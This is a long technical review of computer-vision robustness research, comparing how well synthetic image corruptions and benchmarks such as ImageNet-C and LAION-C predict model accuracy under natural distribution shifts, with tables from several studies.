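A model's robustness to corruptions is almost no help in predicting its effective robustness on the two sets of photographs. On ImageNetV2, the correlation is 0.24, so robustness to corruptions accounts for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness. On single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust, it accounts for much more, about 37%. Taori and colleagues call the correlations for these tests weak as a group, but they single out the two between corruption robustness and video robustness as significant and worth exploring.

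If the roughly 120 remaining models were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.06 to 0.40 for the correlation of 0.24 and 0.48 to 0.71 for the correlation of 0.61. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the models are variants of the same few networks.

The correlation for ImageNetV2 may also be low because nearly all the models were within about 2 points of the baseline, which left little effective robustness to predict. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images, so a score of 65% has a margin of error of almost a point either way. The models share some of that error because they were tested on the same images, but chance could still explain a fair amount of such small differences. The true correlation may well be higher than 0.24. This hardly matters to a developer, because even the most robust model was only about 2 points above the baseline.

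Robustness on ImageNet-A did not correlate with either kind of artificial robustness. The way its makers chose the images affects the results. Models with lower standard accuracy than a ResNet-50 scored close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, about what random guessing among its 200 classes would give. Above the ResNet-50's standard accuracy, each extra percentage point came with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

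### Objections from the reviewers

One reviewer of the paper by Taori and colleagues objected to ImageNetV2 as the main example of a natural shift, because other researchers had just traced most of the accuracy drop on it to statistical bias in how its makers selected the photographs. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, models' accuracy drops 11% to 14% on ImageNetV2, but only 3.6% after correcting for this bias. The reviewer softened the objection after learning of a study in which people did about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but still thought ObjectNet should come first.

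Putting ObjectNet first would have made the result look worse for artificial tests, since both of its correlations are zero or negative.

Another reviewer asked why some of the video correlations were fairly strong. A third wanted evidence from beyond ImageNet, whose makers had selected its photographs carefully. The testbed still contains no medical scans, satellite images or wildlife camera photos, and Miller and colleagues' results on such data suggest that models can behave quite differently there.

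### Single corruptions predict better than the average

Taori and colleagues also correlated robustness to each alteration with robustness on each natural test. No single alteration was a good predictor for every test. Robustness to changed brightness was the best predictor for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.48.

Those figures are for images saved as JPEG files. For brightness changes applied in memory, the correlations were only 0.34 and 0.11. If file compression makes that much difference, brightness itself probably doesn't explain the link between the two kinds of robustness. The best of more than 40 artificial tests will also look somewhat better than it is, because part of its lead is luck.

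Training a ResNet-50 on brightness changes barely improved its effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which was −0.28 points, compared with −0.36 for a similar network without this training. Its standard accuracy fell by almost a point.

Colour saturation is an even clearer case. An ordinary network lost 12 points on photographs with altered saturation, while a network trained on such changes lost just 1. But on the test with neighbouring video frames, the ordinary network lost 19 points and the specially trained one lost 18, so the training barely helped against this natural shift.

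Taori and colleagues also explain why an earlier study by Gu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Gu's team found correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on videos and accuracy under colour changes. In the testbed, the comparable correlations for effective robustness ranged from about 0.1 to 0.5. Gu's team had not fully corrected for standard accuracy, and higher standard accuracy raises both scores. The two studies also prepared their video frames differently, so standard accuracy may not explain the whole gap.

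### Adversarial training and neighbouring video frames

Artificial and natural robustness were most closely linked in the test with neighbouring video frames. Effective robustness to attacks correlated with effective robustness on this test at 0.84 for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.70 for YTBB-Robust. For corruptions, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.52. A plausible explanation is that adversarial training teaches a model to give the same answer when an image changes very slightly, and neighbouring frames differ very slightly.

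Adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points above the baseline on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 points above it on YTBB-Robust. But adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 got 62.4% of ordinary ImageNet photographs right, compared with 76.1% for the usual version. As a result, adversarially trained networks were often less accurate than the usual versions on the videos too. The average loss of 8.5 points mentioned earlier for adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 was on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and on YTBB-Robust they lost 0.7 points.

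The robustness claim is fairly well supported here, but a developer who acted on it could still end up with a less accurate model. Only one network, EfficientNet-L2, combined high accuracy with much effective robustness on neighbouring frames. It was very large and had also been trained on 300 million extra images.

On single frames from YTBB-Robust, some training on altered images helped. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG compression gained 6.3 points over the ordinary network and was 5.4 points above the baseline. Networks trained on Gaussian noise and on a mixture of four corruptions gained 4.0 and 5.0 points. The frames come from YouTube, so compression may be part of what makes them hard, though Taori and colleagues leave the cause open. On ImageNetV2, the JPEG-trained network was slightly below the baseline.

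### The reply from Hendrycks and colleagues

Hendrycks and colleagues built new test sets to find out whether data augmentation helps under natural shifts. The best known is ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 images of paintings, sculptures, toys, tattoos and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's annotators were told to collect only photographs, so models trained on ImageNet have had few renditions to learn from.

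An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of the photographs in these classes and 63.9% of the renditions. The researchers then tried several kinds of augmentation. AugMix applies random combinations of simple operations, such as shifting an image or reducing its number of colours. DeepAugment, their own method, takes a second network that normally compresses or sharpens images, randomly disturbs its internal calculations, and passes each image through it. The output shows the same object with strange distortions.

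With both methods together, the error on renditions fell from 63.9% to 53.2%, while the error on photographs stayed about the same at 8.0%, so higher accuracy in general can't explain the gain. Adding speckle noise to the training images lowered the error on renditions only to 62.1%. Adversarial training raised it to 68.6%.

The results were much weaker on StreetView StoreFronts and DeepFashion Remixed. For StoreFronts, the researchers trained networks on North American images from 2019. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an error of 27.2% on similar images, 28.6% on images from an older camera, 27.7% on images from 2017, and 28.3% on images from 2018. On images from France, its error was 56.7%. AugMix lowered the French error to 55.4%, but it also lowered the North American error by about half a point. DeepAugment raised the French error to 59.1%.

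On DeepFashion Remixed, which varies how clothes appear in a photograph, AugMix raised the average score under shift from 55.1 to 57.3 out of 100 and the standard score by slightly more, from 77.6 to 80.4. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no method did substantially better on this dataset than its standard score would suggest. If the dataset is a resampled shift, as Koh and colleagues would classify it, this is evidence that robustness to altered images doesn't carry over to resampled ones either.

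The table combines both teams' figures for ResNet-50. Every column except the last gives accuracy in percent. The storefront networks were trained with the same methods, but on storefront images.

| Training | Corrupted ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R | French storefronts | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.6 | 36.1 | 43.3 | −0.8 |
| AugMix | 50.8 | 41.1 | 44.6 | −0.5 |
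| DeepAugment | 53.9 | 42.2 | 40.9 | +0.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 58.3 | 46.8 | – | −0.1 |

The four networks rank in the same order on corrupted photographs and on the artwork in ImageNet-R. However, DeepAugment does better than AugMix on corrupted photographs but almost 4 points worse on French storefronts. The combined training gains almost 17 points on corruptions but less than a point of effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

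### What the two teams still dispute

Taori and colleagues responded by adding ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their testbed, and they confirmed the main result. With DeepAugment and AugMix together, ResNet-50 had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, and the larger ResNeXt-101 had 11.2 points. The same combination gave none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

Across all the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNet-R had a correlation of 0.35 with robustness to corruptions. The correlation was 0.76 among models with robustness treatments other than adversarial training. A developer could therefore use corruption tests to compare how well augmentation methods would do on artwork like that in ImageNet-R, but the tests would be less reliable for comparing an augmented network with an adversarially trained one.

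The two teams got different results for adversarial training on artwork. Hendrycks and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost almost 5 points on ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network with extra denoising layers, which gained 5.7 points. They don't know why adversarial training helps there, and suggest testing it on the same network that was used with DeepAugment.

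The two teams largely agree on the facts. Both found that augmentation helps a lot with renditions but fails on several other natural shifts, and that no method works on all of them. Both recommend testing models on several natural shifts.

Hendrycks and colleagues call their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, partly because methods that helped with simulated corruptions also helped with real blurry photographs. Taori and colleagues disagree, arguing that average performance across corruptions is not a comprehensive measure of robustness and doesn't predict natural robustness in general.

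The dispute looked sharper than it was because Hendrycks and colleagues were answering a draft from late 2019. They describe it as claiming that robustness treatments cannot help under natural shifts, which a single success is enough to refute. The published paper says only that current treatments bring "little to no consistent improvements on real data", which is compatible with one success on artwork.

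The phrase "resounding validation" is too strong given the storefront results in the same paper. A better summary, also from Hendrycks and colleagues, is that some methods help when textures and fine detail change, but not when the change is geographic. Distorting training images makes a network rely less on texture, and a photograph of a lighthouse differs in texture from an embroidered one. French shops differ in architecture and design, which none of these distortions imitate. This explanation fits the data, although nobody tested it by varying texture and architecture separately.

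The size of the shift may also matter. Ordinary networks lose 56 points on ImageNet-R, which leaves a lot of room for one method to beat another. On ImageNetV2 they lose much less, and almost all lose the amount their standard accuracy predicts.

### A parallel study from Google

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared 39 models on 23 robustness measures. They covered several of the same datasets, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, the two video sets and ImageNet-C, the standard collection of corrupted photographs. They found that the models ranked in much the same order on all the measures.

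This is consistent with the low correlations in the larger testbed because it concerns accuracy, and more accurate models tend to do better on everything. To see what the tests add, Djolonga and colleagues sorted the models into 12 groups by type and training, then tried to guess a model's group from its scores. Adding a robustness score to the standard ImageNet score improved the guesses only slightly. Scores on new datasets and videos helped more than scores on tests derived from ImageNet photographs, such as ImageNet-C. Still, this measures how well a test distinguishes types of model, which isn't quite the same as how well it predicts performance under a natural shift.

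They also measured how well the models learned 19 new tasks from 1,000 labelled examples each. Average robustness had a correlation of 0.73 with performance on these tasks. The correlation fell to 0.12 after they subtracted standard accuracy from the robustness score, so the original score seems to have mostly measured general accuracy.

One of their experiments helps with the method claim because it changes only the resolution at which existing models process test images, which most networks keep fixed. Choosing a better resolution considerably raised accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A in most cases. On ImageNet-C, the best resolution was often the one used in training, because the corrupted images come already cropped to a small size and enlarging them adds no information. A developer who judged this change by corrupted images would have rejected something that helps with real photographs.

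Both teams found that scale helped more than most special treatments. When Djolonga and colleagues increased the training data from 1 million to 13 million images and trained for ten times as long, errors under most of the shifts fell by 20% to 30%. Larger networks reduced errors by a further 5% to 20%. Taori and colleagues were more cautious. Some of their models with extra data were above the baseline, but a network trained on 300 million images from Google was 0.2 points below it on ImageNetV2. Training on random subsets of ImageNet, as small as 1/32 of its images, changed accuracy but not effective robustness. More varied data may help, but neither study separated the effect of variety from that of quantity.

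### CLIP is robust to natural shifts but not to corruptions

These 2020 results cover the networks of that time, nearly all of which learned from labelled photographs. Many newer models learn from captioned images on the web. OpenAI's CLIP, an early example released in 2021, classifies a picture by finding the text description that fits it best, and it needs no training on ImageNet.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to CLIP, using seven natural shifts, three kinds of altered images and eleven types of attack. The table shows accuracy for two network designs, each in an ordinary version trained on ImageNet and a CLIP version.

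| Test | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-B/16, ordinary | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (standard) | 76.1 | 59.9 | 84.2 | 66.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 62.7 | 52.6 | 74.1 | 62.5 |
| ObjectNet | 35.8 | 39.8 | 51.1 | 53.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 35.1 | 60.5 | 50.9 | 77.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 22.2 | 35.5 | 38.1 | 48.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.8 | 22.8 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| YouTube video frames | 50.1 | 56.7 | 64.8 | 64.1 |
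| ImageNet-Vid frames | 60.1 | 64.9 | 81.8 | 80.3 |

The CLIP versions were 16 to 17 points less accurate than the ordinary models on ImageNet, but more accurate on most of the natural shifts. Wang and colleagues write that CLIP was more accurate on all of these shifts except ImageNetV2. That is true for ResNet-50, but the CLIP version of ViT-B/16 was also slightly less accurate on ImageNet-A and both sets of video frames. Its effective robustness is still high because it was only slightly behind on those sets despite being far behind on ImageNet.

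On altered images and attacks, CLIP was on average 11.8 points less accurate than the corresponding ordinary models. Much of that gap probably reflects CLIP's lower standard accuracy, since Wang and colleagues describe its effective robustness on these tests as comparable to that of the ordinary models. So CLIP had substantial effective robustness under natural shifts but little or none under artificial ones. A developer who relied on corruption tests would have missed its robustness to natural shifts. The 2020 testbed found the opposite pattern in augmented networks, which were robust to corruptions but not to new photographs.

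Some of that strength may be overstated. CLIP wasn't trained on ImageNet, and Shi and colleagues showed that a model looks more robust than it is when the standard test poorly matches its training data. Wang and colleagues also suspect that CLIP's training data included some of the test images or very similar ones.

The second problem affects ImageNet-R in particular. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes CLIP models trained on web images that were all natural photographs, all renditions, or a mixture. The choice of training images changed the models' effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch but barely affected it on sets of new photographs. ImageNet-R may hardly be a shift for a model trained on thousands of cartoons, so that model's results are hard to compare with those from 2020, when most of the networks had been trained on almost no cartoons.

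Robustness also varies among CLIP models and from one kind of shift to another. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 CLIP models with 127 models not trained on captions, using groups of ImageNet photographs in which, for example, the object is unusually small or partly out of view. Relative to their overall accuracy, the CLIP models did better than the others on six of ten factors, including texture, shape and colour, but worse on unusual poses and partial views. CLIP models trained on one web collection handled shape better, while those trained on another handled pose and background better. So a single robustness score, whether measured on artificial or natural shifts, is a poor predictor of how a model will do under a particular shift.

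### Results from 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have repeated the full 2020 comparison with current models, though recent studies cover parts of the question. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) describes research on robustness to corrupted images as less mature for large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, than for image classifiers.

Some researchers have replaced the old corruptions with harder or more realistic ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C is no longer a fair test of models whose web training data included blurred and compressed images. They designed six very artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from many smaller pictures, and tested 58 image models as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Among nine models with the same web training data, scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about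 10 points on other robustness tests. People are unlikely to need models that recognise objects in such distorted images, so these differences are useful only if they predict robustness to natural shifts, which still needs to be shown.

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add realistic weather and styles in gradual steps, from light snowfall to an object covered in snow. Across more than 40 classifiers, the ranking changed with both the type and strength of the shift, so the best model in light snow may not be the best in heavy snow. This is a problem for the averages used in the 2020 studies, because Taori and colleagues averaged each corruption over five strengths before comparing it with natural shifts. Dünkel and colleagues also matched their generated images to real photographs taken in bad weather and found close visual resemblances. This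 makes it more plausible that models would rank similarly on both, but confirming that would require comparing the rankings.

The most recent evidence comes from *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (November 2026), which presents CDIM, a method that improves CLIP by adjusting the model during use, based on the unlabelled images it receives. CDIM's developers tested it on corrupted images and on four sets of natural ones. It beat the strongest earlier method of this kind by 0.7 points on ImageNetV2, 0.8 on ImageNet-A, 1.1 on ImageNet-R and 1.7 on ImageNet-Sketch.

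This gives the method claim some support with a newer type of model. The pattern resembles the one from 2020, with the smallest gain on ordinary new photographs and the largest on drawings. But these are differences in accuracy, so they don't show whether CDIM also raises effective robustness.

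## When does a simulated corruption predict its real counterpart?

Most of the natural shifts in the ImageNet comparisons had no simulated counterpart. There is little reason to expect a network's accuracy on images with added fog to predict whether it will recognise a chair lying on its side. A simulated corruption has a better chance of predicting real performance if it imitates a known physical cause, such as snow or an unsteady camera. Researchers can check this by photographing the real condition, and in such checks the predictions have ranged from very good to little better than guessing.

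### Simulated and real weather

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The models were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries in ordinary weather.

For the artificial shifts, the researchers applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to Cityscapes images at the third of five strengths. For the natural shifts, they used ACDC, a set of photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. To score each model, they divided the area where its regions overlapped the true ones by the total area that either covered, and averaged the result over the classes.

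The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that, of two models picked at random, the one with the better simulated score also has the better real score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The conversion assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution.

| Simulated test | Real test | Correlation | Chance of picking the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.759 | 77% |
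| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

A simulated corruption's name is a poor guide to which real condition it predicts. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog much better than simulated fog did. The frost corruption lays a partly transparent picture of frost over the image, and Agnihotri and colleagues think this may affect a model much as fog does. Simulated snow predicted performance in real snow well, although the two look quite different to a person. Brightness, the counterpart for night, did worst, perhaps because it changes the whole image at once, while a street at night has headlights, glare and deep shadows. ACDC's rainy scenes have no counterpart among the 15 corruptions.

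The paper lists 26 combinations of model design and underlying network for Cityscapes. If the analysis included all of them and they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would be about 0.72 to 0.94 for snow and −0.04 to 0.65 for fog. So the correlation is probably higher for snow than for fog, but robustness to simulated fog may not predict robustness to real fog.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the correlation of 0.759 that researchers don't need to photograph such conditions, though they also say that the simulations aren't reliable for every type of corruption. That caveat matters more to a developer whose cars will drive in fog or at night.

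### How much of this is general quality?

These correlations are between raw scores, so they may arise only because some models are better at everything, as in the earlier example with four models. If the simulated average and the ACDC score each had a correlation of 0.87 with scores on ordinary Cityscapes images, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.76 between them.

Kamann and Rother (2020) found in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* that better segmentation models were also more robust to corruptions in most cases. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark that repeats the ACDC comparison, also reports some correlation between performance on ordinary images and under the worst corruption.

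To correct for the models' general quality, researchers would need each model's score on ordinary images, simulated corruptions and ACDC. Agnihotri and colleagues show the corruption and ACDC scores only as points on plots, but the larger benchmark's complete evaluations are public, so researchers could probably make the correction.

If moderate brightening does little damage, a model's score on brightened images is close to its score on ordinary ones. The weak correlation of 0.270 between scores on brightened images and performance at night would then mean that ordinary performance is also a poor guide to performance at night, and that general quality can't explain everything.

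More realistic simulations might predict real performance better. Real fog hides distant cars more than near ones, and newer "3D" corruptions imitate this by accounting for the scene's depth. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* compares these with older, flat corruptions on 61 object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects they find. The detectors' average scores under the two types were closely correlated, although the detectors failed almost completely under 3D fog and two kinds of 3D motion blur. Extra realism may therefore change how far scores drop more than it changes how the models rank. The detector tests included no real fog, so it is still unclear which type predicts real performance better.

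### Real blurry photographs

The dataset Real Blurry Images makes it possible to correct for a network's general quality. Hendrycks and colleagues collected its 1,000 photographs by searching Flickr for the names of ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry". They compared ten networks on these photographs and on four simulated blurs from ImageNet-C, which imitate an out-of-focus lens, frosted glass, camera motion and zooming. The table gives error rates in percent. All the networks are versions of ResNet-50 except the larger ResNet-152.

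| Network or training | Ordinary photographs | Simulated blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 |
| Images redrawn in artistic styles | 25.4 | 61 | 56.7 |
| Self-attention layers | 22.4 | 62 | 56.5 |
| Ten times as much labelled data | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
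| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| Adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |

Every change that reduced errors on ImageNet-C as a whole also reduced them on real blurry photographs. Adversarial training increased both.

Among the nine networks that were not adversarially trained, the error on real blur has a correlation of 0.94 with the error on simulated blur and only 0.25 with the error on ordinary photographs. Adding the adversarially trained network, which is far worse than the others at everything, changes these correlations to about 0.87 and 0.94, which misleadingly makes the simulated test look unnecessary. When we control for the error on ordinary photographs, the correlation between the errors on simulated and real blur is about 0.97 with or without that network.

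The type of corruption seems to matter too. Across the nine networks without adversarial training, and after the same correction, simulated Gaussian noise has a correlation of about 0.71 with real blur, compared with 0.97 for simulated blur. With so few networks, some of that difference could be due to chance.

This is some of the best evidence for the robustness claim, since performance on simulated blur predicts something about performance on real blur that ordinary accuracy doesn't. But it comes from ten closely related networks and a small test set. A score on 1,000 photographs has a margin of error of about ±3 points, so small gaps between methods such as AugMix and DeepAugment are weak evidence of a real difference.

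The simulated test also overstated the gains. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced error by 20 points on simulated blur but only 7 points on real blur. Across the nine networks, each one-point gain on simulated blur corresponded to a gain of about a third of a point on real blur. A developer could use the simulation to choose a training method, but not to estimate how many errors it would prevent on real blur.

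Blur may be easier to imitate than fog because an out-of-focus lens mixes light from neighbouring points, and a simulation can do nearly the same with neighbouring pixels. The effect of fog depends on distances, which a photograph doesn't record. But this can't be the whole explanation, since simulated snow worked well without using distances either.

### Choosing corruptions when the real shift is unknown

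A developer often doesn't know which condition to imitate. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) therefore looked for a set of corruptions that would predict performance under many natural shifts. They started with 40 candidate corruptions and measured how much each pair overlaps, meaning how far training a network on one also protects it against the other.

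Let m₀ be an ordinary network, m₁ the same network trained on corruption 1, and m₂ the same network trained on corruption 2. Let R₁ and R₂ be the share of its usual accuracy that a network keeps under each corruption. The overlap score is

O = ½ [ (R₂(m₁) − R₂(m₀)) / (R₂(m₂) − R₂(m₀)) + (R₁(m₂) − R₁(m₀)) / (R₁(m₁) − R₁(m₀)) ],

with negative results set to zero. For example, suppose an ordinary network keeps 50% of its accuracy under noise. Training on noise raises this to 90%, and training on blur raises it to 70%, which is half the benefit. If training on noise gives a quarter of the possible benefit against blur, the overlap is (0.5 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.375.

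Laugros and colleagues then grouped corruptions with similar patterns of overlap. Five of the six groups have a clear theme: spatial changes (such as rotation), blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions. The sixth is a mixture. To check the groups, they measured how much accuracy 21 image models lost under each corruption. The average correlation between these losses was 0.67 for corruptions in the same group and 0.10 for corruptions in different groups. A model that is robust to blur may therefore be no more robust than others to colour distortions.

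Next, they drew thousands of random benchmarks from these groups and compared the 21 models' average accuracy drop on each benchmark with their drop on natural test sets. The table gives the correlations. The older benchmarks are ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. ImageNet-P measures how often a model changes its answer between slightly altered versions of an image. The last column shows a new selection by Laugros and colleagues.

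| Natural test | 6 corruptions, 2 groups | 6 corruptions, 6 groups | 18 corruptions, 6 groups | Older benchmarks | New selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.44–0.57 | 0.69 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.79 |
| ObjectNet | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.81 |

Spreading six corruptions over six groups instead of two raised the correlations by 0.03 to 0.06, and using 18 corruptions instead of six added another 0.03 to 0.04. These gains are consistent but small. The new selection did clearly better than the older benchmarks on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, about the same on ObjectNet, and worse on ImageNetV2.

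All these correlations are much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNetV2. One likely reason is that Laugros and colleagues measured robustness by the raw drop in accuracy, which, unlike effective robustness, isn't corrected for standard accuracy.

Laugros and colleagues write that their 21 models had comparable standard accuracy, but the models include the small ResNet-18, a very large network trained on extra data, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. A raw drop in accuracy can be misleading when models differ this much. Of the ten networks in Hendrycks and colleagues' main comparison on ImageNet-R, the adversarially trained one made the most errors on renditions but had the smallest drop in accuracy, because it was already so inaccurate on photographs.

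The comparison between narrow and varied benchmarks is more trustworthy than the size of the correlations, because the same 21 models were tested on both kinds of benchmark. It suggests that developers who don't know which shift to expect should at least avoid a benchmark made mostly of noises and blurs.

### Simulated and real spelling mistakes

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) trained translation systems on text with artificial spelling errors and tested them on real errors that people had made. None of the systems trained only on artificial errors did well on the real ones.

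To find out why, Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 real errors in German. About 34% came from the sound of the language, as when someone writes "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were missing letters. Their artificial errors didn't directly imitate either kind. The sample is small, but it shows a specific mismatch, which papers on image benchmarks have seldom identified. It also suggests imitating real errors more directly, although Belinkov and Bisk expect that this will require more knowledge of how a language sounds and forms its words.

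*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that training on artificial errors significantly improved the translation of text with many real misspellings. This result is more encouraging than the previous one, but the two are compatible, because a system can do much better than one trained on clean text and still translate misspelled text badly.

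The later test was also partly artificial. The misspellings were real, but the experimenters inserted them into clean sentences at random, with a set probability for each word. People, however, are more likely to misspell rare words, and someone who makes one mistake may well make several. The test therefore shows that the training helps with real misspellings, but not how much it would help with a real person's writing.

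Both studies used translation systems that predate large language models. Current language models are trained on a lot of misspelled web text, so they may handle such errors well without special training.

### When the model has already seen the corruption

Models trained on web images have also seen many corrupted ones, which is why Li and colleagues designed LAION-C to replace ImageNet-C. They searched LAION-400M, a huge collection of captioned web images, and easily found pictures resembling all four families of ImageNet-C corruption: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. A model may therefore score highly on ImageNet-C only because it has seen similar images in training.

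How much a model's earlier exposure to a corruption matters depends on what the developer wants to know. If the model was trained on thousands of blurry photographs and its users will send it more of them, that exposure helps, and simulated blur may still predict how well it will do. But the same score can mislead a developer who takes it as evidence that the model can handle a condition absent from its training data.

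Exposure doesn't guarantee robustness either, as CLIP's weak results on corrupted images show.

LAION-C uses distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. Besides the mosaics of small pictures, it shifts strips of the image sideways, redraws the image in short vertical lines, covers it with geometric shapes or small pieces of other pictures ("stickers"), or brightens and darkens it in a checkerboard pattern. As further evidence that these distortions are novel, Li and colleagues report that web-trained models do worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, and that LAION-C is further from web images on a standard measure of the distance between image collections (about 70, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C). Neither result is conclusive, because severity alone can make a distortion hard or far from ordinary images.

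Training a network on specific distortions can greatly improve its accuracy on them. Li and colleagues further trained a large web-trained network on images with LAION-C's six distortions. Its average accuracy on such images rose from about 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on undistorted images hardly changed. If these distortions became common in training data, the benchmark would have the same problem as ImageNet-C.

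ImageNet-C and the newer LAION-C still rank models in largely the same order. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so the two tests put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order. LAION-C also seems to add little information beyond standard accuracy. Across the 16 networks whose scores Li and colleagues publish in full, the correlation between LAION-C scores and standard accuracy is about 0.95, so standard accuracy accounts for roughly 90% of the variation in LAION-C scores.

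### Comparing models with people

Li and colleagues also tested 19 students, who each viewed 600 distorted images for 2.5 seconds each and assigned each image to one of 16 classes. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so about six people saw each distortion. The table gives percent accuracy for the best participant, the average participant, EVA-G (the network with the highest overall score) and GPT-4o (a general-purpose model from 2024).

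| Distortion | Best person | Average person | EVA-G | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0 | 50.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Vertical lines | 55.3 | 43.6 | 53.6 | 45.4 |
| Shifted strips | 78.7 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 65.1 |
| Light and dark checkerboard | 63.4 | 53.1 | 97.2 | 80.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 40.4 | 34.3 | 81.0 | 54.2 |
| Stickers | 35.7 | 29.1 | 53.4 | 36.5 |
| Average | 55.2 | 47.0 | 67.5 | 54.1 |

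Only a few years earlier, people had easily beaten the best models on distorted images. Li and colleagues find the change reassuring, since the models' training data probably didn't include these distortions. They also found that models and people tend to fail on different images. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means identical mistakes, no model scored above about 0.45.

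One reason may be that the models use the background. At the highest strength, stickers hide more than 90% of the object, but some models still classify it correctly, probably from the scenery that remains. Relying on scenery could fail under a natural shift that puts familiar objects in unfamiliar places.

Another reason may be a less obvious kind of prior exposure. EVA-G was trained partly by filling in hidden parts of images, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may help a model recognize covered objects. Their results for images with stickers fit this idea, since the four networks trained by filling in hidden parts scored between 35% and 53%, and none of the other twelve scored above 25%. But two of those four got only about 12% of the images with geometric shapes right, so training with one kind of covering didn't prepare them for another.
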